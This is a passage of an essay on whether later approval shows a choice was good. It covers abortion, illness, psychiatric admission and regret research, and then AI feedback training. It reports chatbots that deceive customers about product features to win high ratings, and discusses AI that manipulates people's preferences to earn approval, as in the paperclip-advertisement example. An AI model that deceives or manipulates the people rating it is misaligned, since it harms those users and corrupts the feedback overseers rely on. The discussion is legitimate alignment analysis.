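The assistant could serve the lentils on Friday and ask Alice a week later whether it did the right thing, instead of asking her on a quiet morning whether she meant her instruction. If she says yes, that is good evidence for the lentils only if she would have said no had it served a burger. If she would have approved of either dinner, the assistant learns very little from her answer about which one it should have served.

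Alice eats only one dinner, so nobody can check this in her case. But when many people want the same thing and only some of them get it, researchers can ask both groups about it for years afterwards.

### The Turnaway Study

Between 2008 and 2010, researchers from the University of California, San Francisco recruited 956 women who had sought an abortion at one of 30 American clinics. Most had the abortion, but the clinics turned others away because their pregnancies were up to three weeks past the limit. Interviewers telephoned all the women about a week later and then every six months for five years.

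*Emotions and decision rightness over five years following an abortion* (Rocca, Samari and colleagues, 2020) analysed the answers of 667 women who had an abortion. At every interview, about 95% said that, given the situation, the decision had been right for them. In a statistical model that allows for dropouts and differences between the women, the estimated share rose from 97.5% after a week to 99.0% after five years. Among women who had found the decision very difficult, it rose from 94.6% to 97.9%. Strong feelings of any kind mostly faded, and after five years relief averaged 1.0 and regret 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 4.

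Only 37.5% of eligible women agreed to take part, and 85% of those completed the first interview. Of the 667 women, 72% gave an interview in the last two years, so the late answers come from less than a quarter of eligible women. The women who dropped out had started with much the same feelings as those who stayed, but the women who never joined may have been different. Reardon, Coleman and Schumm (2025) also argue, in *Is relief the most common reaction to abortion?*, that women recruited at clinics may censor what they report. Reardon works for an anti-abortion research institute.

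*The Effects of Abortion Decision Rightness and Decision Type on Women's Satisfaction* criticises the question for allowing only a yes or no, which leaves out degrees, and for mentioning the woman's situation, which may have directed her attention to how things looked at the time. The first criticism is fair, but the second describes something close to a strength, because whether a choice was right depends a good deal on the situation in which the person made it.

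The clinics turned away 231 women. Of these, 70 miscarried or had an abortion elsewhere and 161 gave birth, according to *Perceived abortion stigma and psychological well-being over five years* (Biggs, Brown and Foster, 2020). Fifteen of the 161 placed the baby for adoption. Snyder (2024), who directs the anti-abortion group Secular Pro-Life, quotes figures the Turnaway researchers reported in 2021 on how these women's wishes changed. A week after the clinic refused them, 65% still wished they could have had the abortion or weren't sure. This fell to 12% at the first interview after the birth, 7% around the child's first birthday and 4% after five years.

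That last figure rests on few people. Across the whole study, 71% of the women gave an interview in the final two years. If those who gave birth stayed in the study at the same rate, about 114 of them were still giving interviews, and 4% would be about five women. The figure may also leave out some of the most determined women. Among those who gave birth, 29% had found the decision to seek an abortion very difficult, compared with 17% of those who miscarried or went elsewhere for an abortion.

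### Approval on both sides

It is hard to justify citing only one of the two results. Snyder complains that the researchers treat contentment as healthy in women who had an abortion but as a way of coping in women who couldn't get one. Diana Greene Foster, who led the study, once wrote that most women who were denied an abortion "eventually reconcile themselves to parenting". The Christian Institute's *Only 5% of women regret being denied an abortion* also quotes her as saying that nearly all of them "adjust", but she doesn't think this proves they are better off.

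Foster is right about that, but the same caution applies to the 99%. That figure is strong evidence against the claim that most women come to think their abortion was a mistake, and the 96% is strong evidence against the claim that most women refused an abortion spend years wishing they hadn't been. Neither figure shows which group did better. Comparing the groups requires other measures, such as money or health, and people argue about those results too. ANSIRH's *The Turnaway Study*, a summary by the research group that ran the study, stresses the serious consequences of refusal for women's health and wellbeing. Snyder stresses that the early gaps in income and employment had mostly closed by the end of the study.

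The general point is a matter of probability. Approval is evidence that a choice was good only to the extent that people are likelier to approve of good choices than of bad ones:

odds after approval = odds before × P(approval | good choice) / P(approval | bad choice)

Suppose that 96% of people who make a good choice approve of it later, and that 90% of people who make a bad choice also approve of it later (these numbers are invented). If you first thought someone's choice was equally likely to be good or bad, her later approval should raise your confidence that it was good from 50% to only about 52%.

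The interviewers also asked the two groups different questions. They asked one group whether a decision had been right, and the other whether they still wished for a different outcome, which by then would have meant wishing that a particular child didn't exist. A woman might well think that she was right to seek an abortion when she was twenty and broke, and also be very glad that she didn't get one. The results support the first premise of the argument Harman attacked, that a girl who has a baby will later be glad of it, but they don't support the conclusion that she should therefore have the baby.

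Most of the change came between the refusal and the first interview after the birth. Women who placed the baby for adoption reported more negative emotions about the refusal than the others. Both facts suggest that these women changed their minds more because they loved the child than because they slowly reconsidered their reasons.

The groups differed more at first. The Guttmacher Institute, which publishes research on reproductive health, reports that a week after going to the clinic, 90% of women who had an abortion near the time limit felt relieved, compared with 49% of women the clinic had turned away. A survey taken only after five years would miss most of this difference. In the meantime, the women may have learned something, grown used to their lives, or found ways to justify them.

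### Getting used to it

People often cope with illness and disability better than outsiders expect. Ubel, Schwarz and colleagues point out in *Misimagining the unimaginable* that people tend to overestimate how much a chronic illness would affect their feelings. In one study, 49 dialysis patients and 49 healthy people carried handheld computers that prompted them to report their mood many times over a week. The patients were in almost as good a mood as the healthy people, who had assumed that patients would be much unhappier.

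Patients who have adapted to a condition may know something about it that other people don't. This would explain why patients rate their condition higher than the public does. If so, people who have recovered should share the patients' view, since they have lived with the condition too.

In *Misremembering colostomies?* (2006), Smith, Sherriff and colleagues tested this by surveying 195 people who had had a colostomy, 100 of whom had since had it reversed, and 567 members of the public. A colostomy diverts the bowel through an opening in the abdomen, so that waste collects in a bag. The researchers measured the value of life with a colostomy by asking how much lifespan people would give up to avoid one. Someone who considers eight years without a colostomy as good as ten years with one gives life with a colostomy a value of 8/10, or 0.8.

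In *Misremembering colostomies?*, former patients valued life with a colostomy much lower than current patients did. Both groups had experienced life with and without a colostomy, but only the current patients had one when they were surveyed.

The gap could exist without anyone having made a mistake, although the former patients may have forgotten how well they coped, as the study's title suggests. *It must be awful for them* argues that people judge a state of health relative to their own current state, and that changes close to that state matter more to them than equal changes further away. People also tend to mind a loss more than they value an equal gain. A healthy woman sees a colostomy as a loss, while a woman who already has one sees its reversal as a possible gain. They could agree about exactly what life with the bag is like and still value it differently.

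*Happily Hopeless*, a later study by Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues, followed colostomy patients for six months after their operations. Patients with permanent colostomies adapted better than those whose colostomies might be reversed, even though their situation seemed worse. They may have adapted better because they had no reversal to wait for. If so, people can come to approve of a choice partly because they can't undo it, which is no reason to think the choice was good.

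Adaptation has limits, though. In long-running household surveys from Germany and Britain, Richard Lucas found that people's life satisfaction fell after they became disabled and stayed lower. Patients can also overestimate how much they will recover. In *Anticipated adaptation or scale recalibration?*, 44 people with spinal cord injuries expected their rating of their health to rise by 0.16 between the first interview and the third, on a scale from 0 to 1, but it rose by only 0.06.

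People may also change how they use a scale, a problem named in the title of that study. A man who rated his health at 7 when he played football may rate it at 7 again in a wheelchair, because he now compares himself with the other men on the ward. His answers match, but his health and happiness may both have fallen. Similarly, a woman who calls her marriage a success at sixty may define success differently than she did when she married.

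### Defending what one has done

People may also come to approve of a choice because they made it. In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm asked women to rate household appliances and then let each choose one of two to keep. When they rated the appliances again, they gave the one they had chosen a higher rating than before and the one they had rejected a lower rating. Many later experiments found the same effect, and psychologists took this as evidence that people justify their decisions to themselves.

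Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed in 2010 that the pattern could appear even if nobody's preferences had changed. Suppose a woman's true liking is 6 for a toaster and 5 for a radio, but her ratings vary from day to day, and today she rates both 5.5. She chooses the toaster because she does prefer it. If she rates them 6 and 5 next time, the gap has grown by a point, though she likes each exactly as much as before. *Influence of Self-Construal and Culture on Cognitive Dissonance* also notes that researchers have raised many concerns about this procedure. Experiments designed to avoid the problem have still tended to find that choosing changes preferences, so the effect is probably real, but the older studies are a poor guide to its size.

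Another classic method is to have people argue for something they oppose. According to the theory of *cognitive dissonance*, people feel uncomfortable when their actions conflict with their views, and they often relieve the discomfort by changing their views. In the usual version of the theory, this happens mainly when people feel they acted freely, because otherwise they can blame whoever gave the order.

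*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of this by 39 laboratories in 19 countries. It was modelled on a 1983 experiment that found a very large effect with ten students in each group. The main analysis included 3,822 of the 4,898 students who took part. Most of the laboratories asked students to write arguments for raising their own tuition fees. Experimenters simply told some students to begin, reminded others that they were free to refuse, and had a third group write about something neutral.

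The reminder made students feel much freer to decline, but it made no difference to their opinions. On a nine-point scale of support for the unpopular policy, students who received the reminder averaged 2.60, those who received only an instruction averaged 2.66, and the neutral group averaged 2.14. Writing the arguments therefore moved opinion by about half a point, whether or not the students felt they had a choice. They may have persuaded themselves by thinking up reasons. Relief from discomfort is a less convincing explanation, because the students who felt most conflicted while writing ended up less favourable to the policy.

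This weakens the idea that people approve of their choices because they feel responsible for them. The Turnaway Study also weakens it, because the women whom clinics refused an abortion had not chosen to have a baby and so had no such choice to defend. If a similar process affected them, it must not require a choice.

People sometimes defend choices they didn't make. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and two colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked for their reasons, but on some rounds used sleight of hand to give them the other one. People noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. The rest of the time they explained why they had picked a woman they had turned down, and some mentioned features, such as earrings, that the woman they had actually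 picked didn't have. The researchers called this *choice blindness*.

Choosing between faces is trivial, but in 2012 the same group reported a similar experiment on moral opinions. People filled in a questionnaire on a trick clipboard that reversed the meaning of two of the statements they had answered. When the experimenter went through the answers with them, 69% accepted at least one reversed position as their own, and many argued for it. In other experiments, people who had accepted a swapped photograph tended to prefer that face when they chose again.

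A fluent account of why a choice was right is weak evidence about how the person came to make it. A fifty-year-old vet can probably explain very well why she became a vet instead of a pastry chef, but she may have thought of some of her reasons at forty, long after she made the choice.

People can also think better of a decision than the records warrant because they remember the time before it as worse than it was. In *Breast cancer survivors` recollection of their quality of life*, women remembered their earlier ability to work and do everyday activities as 41 out of 100, though they had rated it at 72 at the time. Patients in *A comparison of conventional and retrospective measures of change in symptoms* overestimated how much hernia and gall bladder surgery had eventually helped them. But hip and knee patients in *Agreement between retrospectively and contemporaneously collected patient-reported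 outcome measures* remembered their health before surgery quite accurately.

### What learning would look like

People may still learn from living with a choice, but their later approval alone can't show that they have. To find out, researchers need to look for a pattern that adaptation and self-justification wouldn't produce.

Suppose a hundred people have each lived in both a city and a village, and half now live in each. If 80% of the villagers prefer the village, they may have learned that villages are nicer, or they may simply like whatever they are used to. Surveying only the villagers can't distinguish these explanations, but surveying the city dwellers as well can help. Most of the city dwellers should also prefer the village if experience has taught people that villages are better, but they should prefer the city if people grow attached to wherever they live.

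The colostomy patients fit the second pattern better, since people with much the same experience disagreed depending on their present condition. The city example is more complicated because people choose where to live, whereas ill people don't choose their condition. Those who liked the city may have stayed for that reason, in which case each group would prefer its own home even if nobody had become attached to where they lived. A study can rule this out only if something other than preference determines where people live.

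The economist Steven Levitt set up a website where people stuck on a decision, such as whether to leave a job or a partner, could toss a virtual coin for advice. Many followed the result. Among people facing important decisions, those whose toss came up for making a change were happier six months later, and more satisfied with their decision, than those whose toss came up for carrying on as before. Because the tosses were random, the two groups should have been alike beforehand. If both groups had simply come to like their own outcomes equally well, they would not have differed afterward.

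Levitt relied on people who were already torn and who bothered to report back, so his result is weak evidence about someone who is content in her job. But he compared approval after each choice and found that it was higher after one, which is the kind of evidence that would support deferring to a later self. The evidence would be stronger if people kept their new opinion after returning to their old circumstances, as someone might who spends a year abroad, comes home, and still thinks the trains abroad are better.

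### Patients admitted against their will

The psychiatrist Alan Stone's thank-you theory, proposed in the 1970s, holds that one ground for compulsory treatment should be that the patient would be grateful for it later. On this theory the patient's judgment after recovery is decisive, much as the later self's judgment is in Bratman's no-regret condition, so it matters how many patients actually are grateful.

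The largest study to ask patients about their own compulsory admission recruited 2,326 people in 11 European countries between 2003 and 2005, all within a week of being admitted. After one month and again after three, interviewers asked them, "Today, do you find it right or wrong that you were admitted to hospital?" Patients answered on a scale from 0 (entirely wrong) to 10 (entirely right). The share who gave a score above 5 was 55% after one month and 63% after three.

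The other 37% included the 11% of patients who chose the exact midpoint, which the researchers counted as disapproval, so only about 27% leaned towards thinking the admission wrong. At the extremes, 13% chose 0 and 24% chose 10. But these figures cover only 1,497 of the 4,651 eligible patients. Some of the others had been too ill to interview or had already left hospital, and 826 had refused to take part. Patients who resented the hospital may well have been less willing to help with its research.

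Approval doesn't always keep growing, either. After one month, 45% of patients at 20 other English hospitals thought their admission had been right, and after three months 50% did. In English interviews a year after admission, 40% thought so, though only about half of the patients first interviewed took part.

Some of the patients who still object are probably still ill, and patients with schizophrenia were less likely to approve than others. But the severity of symptoms at admission didn't predict disapproval once the researchers had allowed for other differences between patients. Approval after three months ranged from 46% at the Swedish site to 86% at the Italian one, and the patients' recorded characteristics didn't explain the gap. How the hospital treated them seems to matter too. In *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes*, which covers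 ten European countries, 57.7% of patients whom staff had medicated by force later approved of their admission, compared with 64.6% of the others.

If a hospital treats patients' approval as a sign of recovery and their disapproval as a symptom, nothing they say can count against the decision to detain them. The thank-you theory is worth something only if a patient's refusal to thank the doctors can count as evidence that they were wrong. On these figures, a doctor who detains ten patients because she thinks they will thank her later should expect about four of them not to.

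Patients may also agree that an admission was necessary without being glad of it. In *Experiences of coercion amongst involuntary mental health care users in KwaZulu-Natal*, two-thirds of the South African patients agreed at discharge that they had needed to be in hospital, but only a little over a third were pleased to have been admitted. Few of these patients, in Europe or South Africa, are likely to have asked in advance for doctors to overrule them. People who make that request in a self-binding directive might approve more often.

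### What people regret

People can come to approve of many different outcomes, so a lack of approval is more informative than approval. In the invented example above, 4% of people who chose well and 10% of those who chose badly did not approve afterwards. The chance that someone chose well therefore rises only from 50% to 52% if she approves, but falls to 29% if she doesn't. People also tend to expect more regret than they later feel, so regret that lasts has persisted despite whatever usually makes it fade.

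Most medical decisions leave little regret. In a 2017 systematic review of research on surgery, Ana Wilson and two colleagues found that about one patient in seven regretted the decision. The low figure could mean that surgeons and patients mostly choose well or that patients mostly come to terms with what they chose, and the average can't distinguish between the two. A hospital would learn more by finding out which operations people regret, and whether they regret the result or the decision.

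People can regret a choice without thinking it was wrong. A week after an abortion near the time limit, 41% of women reported some regret, according to the Guttmacher Institute, yet nearly all the women Rocca and colleagues studied thought at that point that the decision had been right. A person's regret can be about having had to make the choice, or about what they lost by making it.

Regrets also change with time. In the 1990s Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec asked people to compare the thing they most regretted doing with the thing they most regretted not doing. When people thought about the past week, 53% regretted the action more, but 84% regretted the inaction more when they thought about their whole lives.

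Gilovich and Medvec suggested that people do more to repair mistakes they made by acting than mistakes they made by not acting. A man who marries the wrong woman can divorce her, or reflect that without her he wouldn't have his children, but a man who never spoke to the woman he liked has nothing to repair. The bad marriage had particular consequences, which came to an end, whereas the man who never spoke can always imagine more that he missed. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman doubted that these later regrets hurt as much as the early ones, and thought many of them were closer to wistfulness. The three eventually wrote a paper together and agreed that regret comes in both forms.

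In 2018 Shai Davidai and Gilovich compared regrets about falling short of the *ought self*, who meets duties, with regrets about falling short of the *ideal self*, who achieves what the person hopes for. When people named their single biggest regret in life, 76% named a failure to live up to the ideal self. The researchers again attribute this to repair. Someone who has neglected a sick friend feels an urgent need to put it right, and often does, but someone who has neglected the piano can keep putting off practice.

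This sort of regret gives information that approval can't. If a woman of sixty is content with her life but still regrets that she never learned to play, part of what she cared about at twenty has lasted forty years without any encouragement. Unlike Parfit, who gave up poetry, she still has the ambition, so it can't be dismissed as a value she discarded. She approves of her life, so asking her about that would probably not reveal the regret.

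But regret about an option someone didn't choose is also biased. The woman compares forty years she actually lived with a piano career she only imagines, and she seems to assume she would have had talent and never developed arthritis.

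## Does later judgment know more, or is it only different?

The woman who regrets the piano has to imagine the life she missed, but a man who bought a television yesterday because a shop's chatbot told him it had 8K resolution (a very sharp picture) can switch it on and check. If he now thinks he shouldn't have bought it, he knows something he didn't know yesterday, so anyone training the chatbot should go by what he thinks today.

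### Rating advice after seeing where it led

Developers commonly train chatbots with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare or rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. Raters usually judge an answer as soon as they have read it. These ratings are *foresight feedback*, because a rater who calls shopping advice helpful is partly predicting how the purchase will turn out. Her prediction depends on what the chatbot told her, so the chatbot can get a high rating by making her too optimistic.

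Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, proposed showing raters the consequences first. Letting real people suffer bad advice would be slow and sometimes unethical, so they simulated the consequences. In their main test, a chatbot knows the features of three products and the customer doesn't. The training works like this:

1. An AI model plays a customer with a fixed requirement, such as 8K resolution, who wants the cheapest product that meets it. She talks to the chatbots of two shops.
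2. After each conversation she buys one of the three products, or nothing.
3. An AI model simulates what happens next, for instance whether the television she bought turns out to have 8K.
4. An evaluator who has read the conversations and seen the outcomes says which shop served her better. In these experiments the evaluator was also an AI model, standing in for a person.
5. Training makes the chatbot likelier to give the kind of answer the evaluator preferred.

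Ordinary training leaves out the third step. Including it removes most of the reward for lying, because a chatbot can persuade a customer that a television has 8K resolution, but the lie doesn't change the picture.

The researchers also scored how well each customer really did. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying something that failed the requirement scored −1. Buying something suitable scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so a customer who paid $1,860 when another 8K television cost $1,438 scored 0.77. After ordinary training, one model's simulated customers were almost perfectly satisfied, at 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but their real score was −0.71. After hindsight training, their satisfaction fell to 0.41 and their real score rose to 0.18. When hindsight training used a much weaker simulator, the real score still rose to 0.12.

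Liang and colleagues then had 200 people each use a chatbot trained in one of these ways. Participants received a requirement, questioned the chatbot, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

| | Ordinary training | Hindsight training |
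|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Buyers who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |
| Real score | −0.16 | 0.43 |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally until they found out what they had bought. A developer who collected only the earlier ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot.

### The same wish with one more fact

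This example supports later judgment about as clearly as any study could, but the features that make it clear also limit how far it generalizes. The researchers assigned the requirement, so there was no question of whether the buyer really wanted 8K or could come to want something else. Anyone can check whether a television has 8K. The later judgment came within minutes, since the median participant finished the whole study in 4 minutes 54 seconds. The study counted choosing to return an imaginary purchase as regret.

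The mathematics behind the method makes the same assumption. Liang and colleagues define the value of what happens to a person as

U = Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ; θ)

Here r is how good things are for her at step t, given the state of the world s and her action a. The discount γ, which is below 1, makes later steps count for less, and θ represents her preferences. They prove that the more steps an evaluator sees, the closer her judgment comes to the one she would give if she saw everything. If γ is 0.9, for example, the steps after t = 10 carry about 31% of the total weight, and those after t = 50 about 0.5%.

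So waiting helps the evaluator as long as θ, which describes the person's preferences, stays the same. If her preferences change, no single θ describes her. Waiting longer then brings the evaluator closer to the verdict of someone who wants different things, which is the problem with final-reward objectives.

Hindsight can also miss what a person was never shown. In one simulated conversation, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The shop had one for $950 and another for $770, but the chatbot, which had been through hindsight training, told her that only the $950 model would do. She bought it, and it had the racks she wanted. She scored 0.81 on the researchers' formula, but she had no way of knowing that she had overpaid. In another version, the evaluator saw all the facts, and satisfaction matched how well customers had done more closely. An evaluator can be given all the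 facts about three dishwashers, but a vet can't find out how her life would have gone as a pastry cook.

### Judgments that no outcome can check

Often, no one later discovers the right answer to a moral choice. Keswani and colleagues studied which of a person's shifting moral judgments an AI should follow. They asked people to decide which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. Participants saw eight facts about each patient, including how long they had waited, how many years of life they would gain, how much they used to drink, and whether they had committed violent crimes. Each session contained 60 pairs. Six of these pairs came up twice in every session, with the details shuffled to make them hard to recognise. The results cover 404 people who completed three to five sessions, about 45 hours apart.

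People changed their answer to a repeated pair 6–20% of the time on average, depending on the pair. They changed it least often when seven of the eight facts favoured one patient, and more often when the facts were evenly split.

To find out whether people's principles had changed or only their answers, the researchers fitted a simple statistical model to each person's choices in each session. The model estimated how much weight she gave to each fact. They then had the models from two sessions judge 10,000 new pairs, and measured how far they agreed beyond chance:

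stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If a woman's Monday and Wednesday models agree on 80% of the pairs, and chance alone would produce 50% agreement, her stability is 0.6. She might contradict herself on a close pair while her weights stay the same, or she might give the same six answers for new reasons. The researchers divided people at the median on each measure. Of the 404 people, 147 were in the steadier half on both measures and 153 were in the less steady half on both. There were 55 with unsteady answers but steady weights, and 49 with steady answers but unsteady weights.

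Describing how people's judgment changed doesn't settle which changes were moral progress. For instance, people with steady answers tended to rely on fewer facts as the sessions went on, but their choices don't show whether this was because they were tired or because their priorities had become clearer.

Keswani and colleagues argue that the wavering wasn't just random, partly because people wavered more on pairs they found difficult. But random error would also change close choices more often than clear ones. Better evidence is that a person's models agreed less the further apart two sessions were, although the correlation was only −0.12. Random error alone shouldn't increase with the time between sessions, so some people probably did change how they decided, but not necessarily for the better.

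The repeated pairs also give a baseline for noise, because each came up twice within a session of about 22 minutes. Someone who contradicts herself in that time probably hasn't changed her moral views. If people contradicted themselves 12% of the time within a session and 15% across a week (invented figures), only the extra 3 points would need an explanation beyond noise.

### Experts rating the same idea twice

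Experts also change their judgments, even in their own field. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate seven research ideas from 0 to 10, then another set of seven after a median of 23 days. Each set had six ideas from an AI and one from a recent paper close to the researcher's own work. The idea from the paper was the same both times, but the researchers didn't know it would be repeated.

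The two ratings of the repeated idea agreed only moderately, with a reliability of 0.586, where 1 would be perfect. By the study's calculation, one researcher's rating would have to move by about 4.4 points to show with confidence that her opinion had changed. The ratings rose by 0.44 points on average, but the plausible range, −0.12 to 1.01, includes zero, so "drifts" in the title is stronger than the average supports. The researchers didn't detectably change how much weight they gave to originality, clarity and other qualities. They seem to have kept the same idea of what makes good research but applied it rather inconsistently.

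Between the two rounds, Zhang and colleagues tuned an AI evaluator to match the first ratings and used it to choose the AI ideas for the second round. The new selection scored 0.29 points higher than the old one, which a developer would normally report as an improvement. But ratings of an idea repeated unchanged in both rounds rose by more than that. After the team subtracted each person's shift on the repeated idea, the new selection scored 0.16 points lower than the old one.

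The tuning may still have helped, because the range around that loss runs from −0.77 to 0.45 and the correction depends on a single idea per person, which people rated unreliably. The study's main practical advice applies either way. Anyone who collects ratings more than once should include some items that stay the same, because otherwise a change in the raters looks just like a change in what they are rating.

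### Two days after the conversation

People often find out how a chatbot's everyday advice turned out, unlike their judgments about kidney patients or research ideas. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave eight people a browser extension that asked them to rate conversations with chatbots about subjects such as homework, shopping and travel. When a related email later appeared, such as a booking confirmation, the extension showed them the conversation again and asked for a second rating. Over two weeks it collected 71 pairs of ratings, with an average of 44 hours between the first and second rating.

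Trust fell in 32 of the 71 pairs and rose in 8. Accuracy ratings fell in 20 and rose in 3. Some of these changes plainly came from learning. One participant, an estate agent, had relied on a chatbot's account of a workplace policy and passed it on to colleagues with complete confidence. A colleague told her that the policy had been repealed, and another source confirmed it. Another participant raised his ratings after reading several papers on the subject he had discussed with the chatbot.

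Other changes are harder to classify. One woman said the repeated surveys had made her notice how readily the chatbot agreed with her, so she became more critical of its praise. She may have learned something true about chatbots in general, but she hadn't found a mistake in any particular answer. Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge they can't fully separate better judgment from changed expectations or hindsight bias, the tendency to think afterwards that one should have seen the result coming.

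The statistical evidence is also weak. Of the five changes tested, only the fall in trust was significant by the usual standard, and only just (p = 0.045). One such result in five tests isn't very surprising. All 71 pairs also came from eight people. The anecdotes are better evidence here than the averages, because another person can check the estate agent's reason for changing her mind.

### Harsher judges of unchanged models

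Much firmer evidence that later ratings differ comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a request, read answers from two unnamed AI models, and vote for one answer, a tie, or "both are bad". Many of the models are versions that their developers don't update. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1,260,967 votes on pairs of such models from May 2023 to August 2024 in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*.

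For the same pair of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17.1%. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that received plenty of votes both early and late in the period. The same voters became harsher by 1.90 points a month, and voters who arrived later were harsher in their first recorded vote. Harder requests don't seem to explain the rise, since it was 1.30 points a month even for easy requests in English, but this relies on difficulty labels because the records don't include the text of the requests.

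When voters picked a winner, they chose the stronger model just as often at the end of 2024 as at the start, but by the end they rejected both answers far more often. The training target would therefore have changed for a developer who trained on whether people found an answer acceptable, but hardly at all for one who trained on which answer they preferred.

Chen and colleagues describe a vote with a simple rule. A voter rejects both answers if the better one falls short of her standard:

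max(qₐ, q_b) < r

qₐ and q_b are how good the two answers seem to her, and r is the least she will accept. Suppose the better answer seems worth 6 and her standard is 5, so she accepts it. A year later she might reject the same answer because her standard has risen to 7. Or her standard might still be 5, but she now notices that the answer cites a book that doesn't exist and marks it down to 4. Her vote is the same either way, and Chen and colleagues say their data can't distinguish the two explanations.

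The voter who spots the invented book knows more about the answer than she did before. The voter whose standard has risen may also know more, but about other answers. She is like someone who was happy with instant coffee until she got used to better coffee. She can now judge better whether instant is the best coffee she can get, but if she now calls it undrinkable, that is mostly because she has become harder to please. A friend deciding what to serve her should still go by her current taste.

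Developers can correct for a shift like this by using models that don't change as a reference. For each of eighteen fixed models, Chen and colleagues estimated the month-by-month rise in harshness from pairs that didn't include that model, then subtracted it from the votes on pairs that did. This reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. But the subtraction removes any change the raters share, including what they have all learned. If most voters had learned during 2024 to spot invented books, they would have rejected more answers from every model, and the correction would have removed the effect of their new skill along with the drift.

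### Telling the earlier self

A better test for learning is to give people the missing fact at the start. Suppose one group rates a chatbot's advice as usual, a second rates it after hearing how it turned out, and a third lives with the result for a month before rating it. The difference between the first group and the third then has two parts:

later − first = (informed at the start − first) + (later − informed at the start)

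In an invented example, people rate the chatbot 3.7 on the spot, or 2.6 if they are told immediately that the television isn't 8K. After a month of watching it, they rate the chatbot 3.2. Learning that the television isn't 8K lowers the rating by 1.1 points, and the month raises it by 0.6, perhaps because people got used to the picture. A developer who waited a month to collect ratings would think the advice was better than informed people thought at the start.

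In the study of 200 shoppers, nobody took a television home, so their hindsight could only consist of information that somebody could have given them before they bought anything. This makes the method more practical, because a developer who can supply the facts doesn't need to wait for the person's later judgment. But the good results provide very little evidence about whether the passage of time improves anyone's judgment.

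Different causes of a changed rating call for different checks, and simply training on the latest rating handles some of them badly.

| Why the rating changed | What could reveal it | Effect of training on the latest rating |
|---|---|---|
| A new fact about the outcome | Other people change their rating in the same way when told the fact at the start | The model improves |
| Closer reading | The rater can point to a flaw that others confirm | The model improves |
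| Noise | People contradict themselves as often within an hour as across a month | The model fits chance variation |
| A higher standard | Ratings of unchanged answers fall together, while rankings hold | Old and new ratings no longer mean the same thing |
| Tiredness | The rater considers more again after a rest | The model neglects things the person cares about |
| A change of values | The change lasts, and no fact accounts for it | The model adopts the new values as though they were better informed |

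Telling people at the start is an incomplete test, because some knowledge can't be conveyed by telling. Paul argued that this is true of what it is like to have a child, so whatever a mother learns from having one would appear in the second part of the difference, along with her love for the child and any change in her values. If the second part is large, something besides hearing a fact changed her judgment, but the ratings can't show how much of that was understanding.

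Keswani and colleagues suggest collecting people's reasons as well as their choices. That should help when somebody can check the reason, as with the repealed policy, and help less when people make up reasons afterwards, as they did for photographs they hadn't chosen. Suppose a woman says in her third session that she no longer thinks past drinking should count against a patient. She may be honestly explaining why her answers changed, and a developer could decide to follow her new view, but nobody can look up a fact that would show it is more accurate than the old one.

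## Can an AI produce the approval it is judged by?

Hindsight training discourages a chatbot from lying about a television's resolution. But if the chatbot persuades the customer that sharp pictures don't matter, she could know everything about her television and still approve of having bought it. Alice's assistant did much the same in the second version of her story, when it soothed away her worries about her health.

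This can happen without anyone intending it. Carroll and colleagues point out that people's preferences are part of the environment that the AI's actions affect, so if changing people earns higher ratings than helping them, training will favour changing them.

### An advertisement for paperclips

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a ten-second advertisement picked by a brilliant marketer who wants the world to contain as many paperclips as possible. A man watches it, and five years later he decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes his time to making them. He can review his reasoning and find nothing wrong with it. An AI that goes by the conclusions he reaches after five years of thought would have to count the advertisement as a success.

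Now suppose the AI can predict all this and has to decide whether to let him see the advertisement. With foresight feedback, it tells him what it predicts, and he judges that future before any of it happens. He sees himself bending wire from morning to night and says no. With hindsight feedback, the AI shows him the advertisement, waits five years and asks him how it went, and he says it was the best thing that ever happened to him. In symbols:

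foresight: choose the action a with the highest J₀(f(a))

hindsight: choose the action a with the highest Jₐ(f(a))

Here f(a) is the future that follows from action a, J₀ is the man's current judgment, and Jₐ is the judgment he would have after living through that future. Suppose he scores the paperclip life at −10 now but would score it at 10 after living it, and would score his ordinary life at 3 either way. An AI judged by foresight feedback would keep him away from the advertisement, because 3 is higher than −10, but one judged by hindsight feedback would show it to him, because 10 is higher than 3.

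Both lines contain the same future and the same facts, so better information can't explain the disagreement. Training on simulated consequences, as in the shopping study, is fairly safe from this problem if an outsider judges the simulated outcome, but not if the developers ask the simulated customer whether she is content.

Foresight feedback also has a drawback. Carroll and colleagues imagine Charlie, who starts using a therapy chatbot while he still endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. If the chatbot follows his initial judgment, it will encourage those patterns, even if he was about to question them.

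### How foresight turns back into hindsight

The man can reject the paperclip life because he understands it. A future with very powerful AI may contain technologies, ideologies and customs that he doesn't understand. Suppose the AI shows him people forty years from now who look delighted and spend their days on something he can't identify. They may have discovered something marvellous, or something may have manipulated them into delight. He can't tell which from how happy they seem, because the paperclip makers are happy too. If he relies on their happiness anyway, as he will be tempted to, he is still judging in advance, but he is in effect letting the people in that future decide.

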